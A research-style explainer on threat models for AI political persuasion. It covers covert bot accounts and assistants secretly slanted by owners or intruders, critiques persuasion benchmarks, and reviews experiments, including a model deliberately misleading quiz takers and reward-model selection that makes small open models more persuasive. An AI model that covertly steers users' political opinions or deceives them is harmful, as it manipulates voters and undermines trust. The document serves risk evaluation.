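# Mass political influence as a threat model for AI persuasion evaluations

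## The threat and the steps from a test score to an election result

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) defined it as the process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and added that a system may do this without anyone intending it. These systems are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to write prose and hold conversations. Academics, AI companies and government institutes now run experiments in which a model argues with people about immigration, wages or a presidential candidate, and they often find that people's opinions change. Determining whether an election result would also change takes several more steps.

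A threat model is an explicit account of who might do harm, how and to what end. In the threat model for mass political influence, an actor uses AI to change enough opinions or votes to alter a collective outcome, such as the result of an election or referendum. The actor might be a party, a foreign government, a company or a rich individual. Scale is central to this threat, because changing a few thousand minds in a country of fifty million voters doesn't change the outcome unless the race is very close.

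An election adds up votes, so the result depends on the average effect over a great many people, most of whom the attacker knows little about. The average hardly matters in fraud against individuals, because a swindler who fails with 999 people and succeeds with the thousandth has still made money. Manipulating a few officials is different again, because the attacker can study each of them for months and needs one particular decision.

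Official definitions tend to combine mass influence with influence over a few powerful people. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by the European Partnership for Democracy (2025), describes harmful manipulation as "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Google DeepMind (2025) defines its danger level by substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", regardless of how many people change. A model with a given test score could be dangerous in a minister's private correspondence but nearly harmless to an electorate.

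### Three routes to a large public

A campaign or a state can start the conversation itself. Campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and volunteers use texting platforms to hold two-way exchanges with voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for such exchanges. With models in place of volunteers, they could hold an almost unlimited number of conversations, but only with voters who reply.

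Covert accounts posting at scale avoid that difficulty, because nobody has to answer them. Burtell and Woodside describe the manual version, known as astroturfing, and give the example of the Chinese government. Observers believe it enlists people to post large volumes of favourable content, which makes the government look more popular than it is. People tend to conform to the views they see around them, so a false impression of popularity can change real opinions, and the apparent number of people making an argument matters more than the argument itself. A language model makes such accounts cheaper to run.

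The remaining route is through an assistant that voters already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. The owner of such an assistant could train or instruct it to favour one side, and an intruder who gained access to its instructions or training data could do the same without the owner's knowledge. Burtell and Woodside imagined a companion chatbot that asks its user about a televised debate and then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate's competence. The actor does not have to buy attention on this route, because the voter starts the conversation, may already trust the assistant, and will probably return the next day. The route is limited by how often users bring up politics and how far the owner can tilt the answers before somebody notices.

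Most of the experimental evidence is about conversation, so it applies much more to the campaign's chatbot and the slanted assistant than to the covert accounts. Developers' tests also tend to focus on conversation. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) frames its tracking of harmful manipulation around "direct human-AI interactions".

### How an experiment measures persuasion

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a typical design. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to groups. Some chatted with a model that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. A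 control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated their agreement with three statements on immigration policy on a five-point scale.

When thousands of participants are assigned to groups by chance, the groups start out nearly alike in party, age and other traits, including ones the researchers didn't measure. A later difference in average opinion between a treated group and the control group must then come from the treatment or from luck. Researchers use that difference as their estimate of the persuasive effect. They usually report the uncertainty due to luck as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95 studies out of 100. When Hackenburg and colleagues had ordinary British survey-takers try to persuade other people, the estimated effect was 4.7 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 6.1.

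The choice of control group matters because people's answers can change without any persuasion. A person asked the same question twice may answer differently the second time simply from having thought about it, and fifteen minutes of pleasant chat may put people in an agreeable mood. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used an active control group, whose members also talked to a chatbot but about a neutral, non-political subject. Subtracting that group's change in opinion removes the effect of conversation itself. It does not correct for some participants guessing which answer the researchers hope for, since only the treated group has heard an argument that could suggest one.

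The units cause more confusion than the design. A scale point is one unit on an opinion scale. A percentage point is one person in a hundred changing an answer or a vote. Chen and colleagues reported both kinds of result from the same experiment. The chatbot's effect on the average of the three statements was 0.363 scale points, roughly 9% of the distance between the ends of the five-point scale. When they sorted answers to the tuition statement into support and everything else, they found that support rose by about 13 percentage points. Neither figure can be converted into the other without the individual answers.

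Writers often confuse points on an agreement scale with percentages of people, because both run from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues label shifts in average agreement on such a scale "percentage points". They also report that 48% of the people who opposed a policy before talking to the AI supported it afterwards. That figure does count people, but it is a raw share, with no subtraction for changes of mind in a control group.

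The distinction is critical for votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election, and rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). This is a shift on the preference scale, which a reader could easily mistake for 4% of Trump's voters changing sides.

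An average shift of 4 scale points could change any number of votes, from none to all, depending on how many people started near the middle of the scale and how unevenly the shift was distributed. Suppose average support among 100 Trump supporters falls by 4 points. If every one of them moves from 90 to 86, no votes change. If eight move from 75 to 25 and the other 92 stay put, eight votes change. If all 100 move from 52 to 48, Trump may lose all their votes.

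Studies can avoid this problem by asking separately how participants would vote, as Lin and colleagues did. After participants talked with the model arguing for Harris, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points, in an analysis the team describes as exploratory. That figure covers supporters of both candidates, so it does not convert the 3.9 figure into votes, but it does measure the change in intended vote share.

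Even specialists sometimes compare effects measured on different scales. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare the effect of political advertising, under one percentage point of vote choice, with a chatbot effect of 2 to 3 points on the preference scale, and write that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". They cite research on advertising for the claim that the chatbot effect is larger. That may well be true, but comparing these two figures cannot establish it.

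### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers a framework for the gap between persuading people in a laboratory and persuading the public. It splits opinion change into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means both encountering and understanding it, and can then accept or reject it. Zaller argues that people who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also more readily notice when a message conflicts with their existing loyalties, and resist it. People who pay little attention would be easier to persuade, but fewer messages reach them.

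Zaller added that most people have no fixed opinion on most issues. When a pollster calls, they put together an answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind first. This is a good reason to be cautious about any survey taken a few minutes after a persuasive conversation, when the model's arguments are still fresh in the participant's mind.

Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested the theory on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought almost entirely over free trade with the United States. Reception rose with political awareness, as the theory predicts. Among the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. Acceptance did not fit the theory, because aware voters were no better than others at matching their opinion on the trade agreement to their prior loyalties. Dobrzynska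 and Blais concede that one election is thin evidence, but it suggests treating reception and acceptance as separate steps and being less sure about which voters resist persuasion.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defended the core of his model but accepted evidence that voters who adopt their party's position on an issue give it little weight when they choose a candidate, even though they repeat it to interviewers. If the same is true of opinions acquired from a chatbot, a large shift in voters' views on a policy could have no effect on their votes.

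Chen and colleagues applied the two steps to AI persuasion. They observed that nearly all research on the subject had tested only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, which guarantees that they receive the message. A real campaign spends much of its money getting people's attention.

### From an effect to a number of votes

The steps fit into one line of arithmetic:

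**net votes = N × c × e × f × r × (1 − o)**

Net votes are the votes that persuasion adds to the favoured side on election day. A voter taken from the rival moves the margin by two, because one side gains a vote and the other loses one. The six terms are these:

| Term | Meaning | Usual source of a value |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of voters the actor targets | size of an advertising audience, contact list or user base |
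| c | conversation rate: share of those people who enter a conversation with the AI | recruitment trials |
| e | immediate persuasive effect on vote choice among people who converse | randomised experiments |
| f | field discount: fraction of the survey effect that would appear in ordinary life | expert judgement; comparisons of surveys with field trials |
| r | retention: share of the immediate effect that lasts until election day | follow-up surveys |
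| o | offset: share of the gain that opposing persuasion cancels | studies of two-sided campaigns |

Zaller's reception step corresponds mostly to c, and his acceptance step to e. His *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) also contains a precursor of the offset, a model of citizens who hear two opposing streams of messages at once. Covert accounts hold no conversations, so for them c has to stand for the share of targeted people who notice the posts.

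Suppose a campaign targets one million voters with a highly persuasive chatbot. In a paid survey, talking to it raises the share of people who intend to vote for the campaign's candidate by 10 percentage points, so e is 0.10. In the campaign itself, 1% of the voters accept the invitation to chat, which gives 10,000 conversations and, at face value, 1,000 new votes. If people chatting idly on a phone are half as responsive as paid participants (f = 0.5), the total falls to 500. If 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, 200 votes remain, and if the other side wins back a quarter of those, the campaign gains 150 votes.

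An advertisement might have a tenth of the chatbot's effect, 1 percentage point, but reach 60% of the same million people. With the other terms unchanged, it would yield 900 votes. The chatbot would score far higher on a test of persuasiveness, but the campaign manager would buy the advertisement because it yields more votes.

Because the terms multiply, doubling any of the first five doubles the result, and a value near zero for any term brings the result close to zero. A better model mainly raises e and has much less effect on c, unless it also makes people more willing to start talking. The slanted assistant worries people because even a small e could matter if c were large.

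The formula can mislead if its terms are measured on different groups of people. People who accept a political chatbot's invitation may be more interested in politics than the average survey participant and harder to persuade, or they may already support the candidate. The effect e should therefore be the effect on the people counted in c. The formula also leaves out voter suppression, which the European Partnership for Democracy lists among the threats to elections. When a rival's supporter stays home, the margin changes by one vote even though the favoured side gains none.

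A typical evaluation estimates one of the six terms, often only through a proxy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They mainly measured changes in policy opinions, which resemble e but are not effects on votes. Lin and colleagues came closer by asking about voting, but their participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so f remains unknown. Vargiu and Nai raised corresponding doubts about voluntary exposure (c) and competing messages (o).

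Chen and colleagues have come closest to estimating the whole product. They measured opinion again after five weeks, tested ways of recruiting people into conversations, and multiplied audience by conversation rate by lasting effect. For the chatbot, they assumed the full survey effect would carry over into ordinary life (f = 1) and made no deduction for an opposing campaign (o = 0). Both assumptions tend to make their vote totals too high.

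Researchers can also avoid estimating most of the terms separately by running a field trial and counting what people do. Aggarwal (2023) reported such a trial of a large digital advertising campaign in an American presidential election. The campaign raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among voters leaning towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, though the standard error of the second estimate was as large as the estimate. These estimates already reflect inattention and forgetting, which is one reason they are so much smaller than the effects found in surveys.

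## Choosing a test: debate wins, persuasion games and measured opinion change

Most persuasion scores do not measure e, the immediate effect of a conversation on vote choice. A model can earn a high score by winning a debate or tricking another model into saying a particular word, without changing any voter's opinion.

The table orders the common tests from least to most relevant to mass influence. Tests near the bottom use real people as the audience and record those people's own beliefs.

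| Test | What the score counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Games between models (MakeMeSay, MakeMePay) | how often another model says a codeword or hands over imaginary money | people, politics, beliefs |
| Debates with an AI judge | how often the judge picks the model as winner | people; any change in opinion |
| Simulated persuadees | movement in the stated opinion of a model that plays a person | evidence that people would move the same way |
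| Rated arguments (ChangeMyView) | how persuasive a text seems to human raters | whether anyone changes their mind |
| Debates with human judges | how often people pick the model as winner | size of any opinion change; audiences that hear only one side |
| Quizzes with prizes | how often people give the answer the persuader wants | political loyalties; questions without a correct answer |
| Opinions before and after, no control group | change in people's own opinions | change that would have happened anyway |
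| Randomised experiment with an active control | persuasive effect on people's own opinions | votes, attention, forgetting, opposition |

Scores from different rows can't be converted into one another, and even scores from two similar tests may not be comparable. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), drawing on theoretical work by Dehnert and Mongeau, states that persuasiveness scores are not comparable between systems that differ in how much they interact with the person.

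### Models that persuade other models

OpenAI has tested its models with two persuasion games. In MakeMeSay, one model has to get another to say a secret codeword in conversation without the other model working out what the persuader wants. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another to hand over an imaginary sum of money. A computer can score both games, so a developer can run thousands of them overnight.

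The games do test whether a model can pursue a hidden aim over many turns, as a covert propagandist must. But getting someone to say "umbrella" does not require changing any belief, and a con artist needs only one payment, whereas a political campaign needs to shift average opinion. The target is also a model trained to be helpful, so the score partly measures how gullible the target is. If a more suspicious model replaces it, the score will fall even though the persuader has not changed.

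Debates with an AI judge have a similar weakness. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which two models defend opposing statements over three rounds and a judge picks the winner. The models are told that "winning the game is the primary objective". If the paper's title is right, a weak AI judge is a poor substitute for a human one. AI judges can also favour a debater for reasons unrelated to the argument. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, models debated subjective questions before another model playing a judge with set views, and the second speaker had an advantage. Models won more often when they defended the position they had endorsed beforehand, yet their arguments for the opposite position were rated higher in quality.

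A developer can instead have a model play an ordinary person and report its opinion before and after a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) checked such simulated persuadees against real ones. People recruited online chatted with GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the chat, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. The team sorted 84 of these conversations by how opinion moved. In 44 of them the person's opinion hardly changed, and in the other 40 it moved a long way early on and then part of the way back.

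Ordinary models told to play a person did not reproduce this behaviour. They scored about 65 on a 100-point scale of human-likeness, against 80 for the real participants. A simulator that kept an explicit record of linked beliefs, and updated them after each message, scored 81. Another model assigned these scores, so they should be treated with some caution. More seriously, the choice of simulator changed the results for the persuaders. A deliberately naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated person 0.076 towards its position on a scale from 0 to 1, but moved the one with linked beliefs 0.069 away. The ranking of leading models as persuaders also changed with the simulator, so a developer who relied on only one could easily misjudge which model was dangerous.

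### Why a persuasive-looking argument may persuade nobody

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI built a test in which models replied to posts from the forum and human raters scored how persuasive those replies were compared with forum users' replies. Chen and colleagues object that OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings to assess the political persuasion risk of its o1 model, although a rating does not show that anyone's attitude changed. The rater may never have held the opinion being challenged, and may be guessing how someone else would react.

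Such guesses are unreliable. O'Keefe's 2018 review, which Chen and colleagues cite, gathered 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance.

AI persuasion evaluations compare models or messages, so only a correlation across models or messages can show that ratings of perceived effectiveness rank them correctly. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) gives some support for using ratings. It combined 40 cases and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and measures such as their attitude afterwards, but this is a correlation across people. Suppose two leaflets both argue for a higher minimum wage. Readers who like their leaflet will tend to favour the policy more,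 perhaps because they favoured it all along. This produces a positive correlation among the readers of each leaflet, but it doesn't show which leaflet changes more minds.

Expert raters aren't much help in predicting which messages will persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked campaign professionals and members of the public which of 172 political messages worked best. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public. American campaigns increasingly run experiments instead of trusting their instincts. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 tests that 51 campaigns ran on one platform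 in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents.

Some factors can also affect ratings of persuasiveness without affecting opinions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people generally rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But when Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, its effect on immigration opinions differed by 0.00 scale points (standard error 0.033). The two experiments used different arguments, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer who relied on ratings might conclude that disclosing the AI would protect people, even though disclosure made no measurable difference to the opinions of Chen's participants.

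### Winning a debate and moving the audience

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model Meta released in 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. After each six-turn debate, five independent raters each picked a winner and scored the speakers on 11 qualities without knowing their identities. The model won 256 of the 500 individual verdicts (51.2%), which is indistinguishable from an even split.

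The model ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average score but won only half the verdicts. The detailed scores suggest this is because it generally beat the humans on clarity, confidence, formality and other aspects of presentation, but only matched them on convincingness, evidence and originality. It would therefore have looked more persuasive on a test that scored presentation than on one that counted wins.

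Belluzzo and colleagues also recorded the raters' opinions before and after the debates. Raters tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether a human or the model had argued for it. This gives mild support for using debate scores as a measure of opinion change, but it is again a pattern across people, and raters may have named a side the winner because it had changed their minds. The raters also had no personal stake in the motions, and the debaters were trying to win a verdict.

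A model can win a debate by a wide margin while barely changing the audience's opinions. Suppose 1,000 people watch a model argue for a higher minimum wage against a human opponent. Each person rates their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, then names a winner. The model wins 700 votes. But 600 of those voters don't change their rating, because they already agreed with the model or because they thought it argued well for a policy they still reject. The other 100 move 10 points towards the model's side. Of the 300 who voted for the human, 270 don't change their rating and 30 move 10 points the other way. The average shift towards the model's side is (1,000 − 300) ÷ 1,000, or 0.7 points.

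If five people switch from opposing the policy to supporting it and two switch the other way, support rises by 0.3 percentage points. In the earlier example of 10,000 campaign conversations, that would yield only 30 votes even if every change of opinion became a vote. After the same deductions for inattention, forgetting and opposition, a model that wins 70% of its debates would gain the campaign four or five votes.

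A low win rate can also mislead. A debate opponent answers every argument, so the score measures how much better one speaker is than the other. Two brilliant speakers might split the verdicts evenly and leave the audience's opinions unchanged, although either could have changed them a lot alone. An assistant that slants its answers has no opponent to rebut it. Llama's score of 51.2% is therefore very weak evidence of how much the same model could influence a voter in a private conversation.

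### A quiz with prizes

A quiz avoids the problem of judged persuasiveness by recording what people do when they have a reason to get the answer right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known one in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which other researchers often cite under Schoenegger's name after an earlier version. In the study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, while the others chatted during the quiz with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one.

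Human persuaders could earn money when quiz takers gave the answer the persuaders were arguing for. Quiz takers received £5 for taking part, and the 50 most accurate of the roughly 700 who chatted with a persuader won another £10 each. The average quiz taker therefore stood to gain only about 70 pence from resisting bad advice, though that is more than most persuasion studies offer.

Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The first figure overstates Claude's influence, because the direction of each push was random and a quiz taker who ignored the chat would still have matched the persuader about half the time.

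The people who worked alone provide a better comparison:

| Quiz takers | Correct answers when the persuader pushed the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader pushed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Those who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude's deception lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice the drop that human persuaders caused. About 91% of Claude's partners realised that they were talking to an AI, and many followed its advice anyway. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by around one point with each question, which Liu and colleagues link to people finding out that it was unreliable.

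This is a real persuasive effect on what people do, but few of them had firm views on the questions. Someone who is unsure about a trivia answer has little to lose by deferring to a confident stranger, and Liu and colleagues think Claude did well because it expressed more conviction. Voters' views on immigration, by contrast, are tied to their loyalties and experience. The quiz is probably better evidence about persuading people of false factual claims, such as a wrong closing time for polling stations, than about changing their political preferences.

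### Recording opinions before and after

Salvi and colleagues measured opinions directly in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Each participant got a random topic and a side to defend, then debated live against either another participant or GPT-4 over several short rounds. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation.

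*Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4, given those details, was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, its advantage was not statistically significant. The 64.4% figure excludes ties, which are common on a five-point scale. If 60 of every 100 comparisons ended in a tie, GPT-4 would come out ahead in about 26 and behind in 14. The figure also doesn't measure how far anybody's opinion moved.

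Participants had no stake in the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that the trial did not reward anyone for persuading well or reaching an accurate view, so the human opponents may have tried less hard than a paid campaigner would. Defending an assigned side in writing might also change a person's mind, whatever the opponent says. The trial is good evidence that GPT-4 could use personal details to out-argue unmotivated strangers, but we can't use it to set a value for e.

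Anthropic used a simpler design to compare three generations of its own models, and found that each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Its summary says that models were "rated" as persuasive, but Chen and colleagues explain that the study measured actual change by asking participants how much they supported a claim before and after reading an argument. They also criticize the study because repeat participants were much more common among readers of the human-written arguments, and because Anthropic compared average effects across different claims instead of comparing human and AI arguments about the same claim.

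A randomised experiment with an active control avoids most of these difficulties and is the right way to estimate the immediate effect. However, it measures opinions, while an election depends on behaviour. This seems to be less of a problem for ranking messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If the same holds for AI models, the model that changes more opinions will usually change more votes too, though we can't tell from the ranking alone how many.

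### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, examined whether AI persuades people better than humans do. Their search, which ended in May 2025, found 112 separate records, but only seven studies met their criteria and reported enough statistics. Those seven included 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants, nearly half of them from experiments by Chen and colleagues.

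The pooled difference was a Hedges' g of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is practically no difference. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, with a small correction for sample size.

An AI that ties with humans can still have changed people's opinions. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the video of the teacher moved opinion by 0.349 scale points, almost as much as the chatbot did, so the difference between them was close to zero even though both worked. For a threat model, such a result suggests that AI adds little persuasive power per person over the human baseline, though it could still add a great deal of total influence if it is cheaper or reaches more people.

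The results behind the average also vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They pool quiz answers, changes in attitude and, for two comparisons of vaccination messages, ratings of how effective the message seemed, so the average mixes perceived persuasiveness with actual persuasion. When they analysed several features of the studies together, results favoured the AI by about half a standard deviation more in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated six quantities from 12 data points, and they warn that the result may not hold up.

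The pooled figure also describes an older generation of models and should not serve as a forecast for current ones. The newest model in the pool is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, newer systems were more persuasive than even world championship debaters.

### Could a game score stand in for an opinion experiment?

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so developers would like to know whether cheap game scores predict their results. A validation study would need perhaps 20 models whose scores on MakeMeSay, MakeMePay or a debate test vary widely. Researchers would randomly assign people to discuss a political issue with one of these models or to an active control, then check whether higher-scoring models produced larger persuasive effects. The correlation has to be measured across models, for the same reason given for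 the leaflets.

The sample would have to be large, because the differences between models may be small. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 scale points, estimating one model's average change with a standard error of half a point takes about 900 people. Twenty models would need 18,000, plus a control group. This is feasible, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have already tested 19 models on more than four times as many people.

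Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so even a score on a mathematics exam might correlate with persuasion. The game would have to predict opinion change better than general ability does. Researchers should also publish predictions for models outside the original set before testing those models on people, since it is easy to find a pattern in 20 data points after the fact.

No published study appears to have done this for any of these games or for debate win rates. Belluzzo and colleagues collected both verdicts and opinions from the same raters, but they tested only one model, and their human debaters averaged about 25 ratings each, too few to measure a small shift. Moore and colleagues' human participants all talked with GPT-5, so their data can't show which simulator ranks the other models correctly. Until someone runs the full comparison, a jump in a game score is a good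 reason to commission a human experiment, and the estimate of e has to come from that experiment.

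## Measuring the immediate shift on policy issues

Several large experiments have measured how far one conversation with an AI moves people's opinions on policy. Their main estimates range from about 3 points to more than 20. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured, whom they recruited and what they compared the AI with, so the estimates are hard to interpret without knowing how each study was designed.

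### How a typical experiment runs

The three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 follow the usual order. British adults recruited through Prolific passed a short writing test, and the survey software drew one political issue for each of them. They rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. The software then randomly assigned them to a control group or to a model prompted to argue for a particular stance using one of eight persuasion strategies. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the three statements again.

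The team's total of 76,977 participants counts responses, which came from 42,357 different people.

Researchers usually estimate the persuasive effect with a regression:

**opinion after = a + b × opinion before + τ × treated**

Here "treated" is 1 for people who talked to the persuader and 0 for the control group, and τ is the persuasive effect. Random assignment would make comparing the two groups fair even without the "opinion before" term, but including the term removes noise, because most of the variation in people's final answers comes from their starting opinions. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.8 with the earlier ratings. The regression leaves a standard deviation of 30 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 18 points, so the team needs only 36% as many people for the same precision.

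A skilled human persuader's conversations resemble one another, so a hundred conversations with her aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence about skilled persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with humans in 2026, many participants took part more than once, so their statistical model included a separate adjustment for each persuader and each person being persuaded.

Dropout after assignment is a bigger danger, because it can leave the randomised groups no longer comparable. In the second of two experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), 2.9% of the people assigned to a chatbot about transgender rights left before giving a final answer, possibly because the chatbot annoyed them, compared with 0.3% of those assigned to an advertisement. If everyone who left the chatbot group would have ended up opposed, the chatbot's estimated effect of 6 percentage points would fall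 by one or two points. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants at this stage. Their main results held when they repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind.

### What made models more persuasive

Averaged over everything the team tried, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 scale points towards the model's side.

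Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 scale points, and chatting with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the chat moved it 3.6 points more. Some of this gain may come from the amount of argument rather than the back-and-forth, since a nine-minute chat contains much more argument than 200 words.

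Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether bigger models persuade better. They measured size by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, and gave a set of openly available models identical further training so that size was the main thing that varied. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.8 scale points of opinion change. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained further in different and undisclosed ways, there was no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. GPT-4o as OpenAI deployed it in March 2025 moved opinion 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are thought to be considerably larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 8.6 points. The two versions were presumably the same size, so the difference must come from the later stages of training.

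The team also trained models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no detectable effect on persuasiveness. The team had more success with a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 scale points to the open models' baseline of 7.3, but only about 0.6 to the commercial models, possibly because their drafts varied less.

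The result for the smallest model in this test matters most for a threat model. In a preprint of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good laptop, from roughly 6 to 9 scale points, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A developer's safeguards on its own chatbot don't stop someone from using this method with another model, although they would first need tens of thousands of conversations labelled with their effect on real people. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and helped run these experiments, withholds such transcripts partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

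Prompting took fewer resources and was nearly as effective. Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 scale points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists had developed for human persuaders did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins with a long period of listening.

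To estimate what a determined actor could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation. They fitted a statistical model to part of the data, used it to predict the effect of conversations in the rest, and measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Choosing by prediction kept them from picking conversations that went well by chance. The average effect was 15.9 scale points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with the stance. The estimate is fairly rough because it uses so few conversations. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is at least 0.7.

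That figure was meant to describe an early 2025 model with every method of increasing its persuasiveness applied at once. A year later, newer commercial models came close without any persuasion training. In the 2026 experiments, they moved opinion by about 13 scale points when instructed only to provide information.

### Personal data adds little

Many people worry that an AI model could use what it knows about a voter to find the argument that will persuade her. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing arguments: they put the person's initial rating and written explanation into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such details along with age, party and other facts, and gave the same information to the reward model. Together these methods added 0.43 scale points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more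 than 1.

Personalisation increases the persuasive effect by about 5%. If the effect on votes grew by the same proportion and everything else in the vote formula stayed the same, a campaign that would have won 1,000 votes with a generic chatbot would win 1,050 with a personalised one.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. In two American experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 people, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on the role of teachers' politics in schools. Participants read a generic message, read one tailored to their survey answers, or had a six-turn conversation with the model. All the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did not do significantly better than the generic one. According to Argyle and colleagues,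 a 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts also found little gain from tailoring, but other researchers have reported significant benefits.

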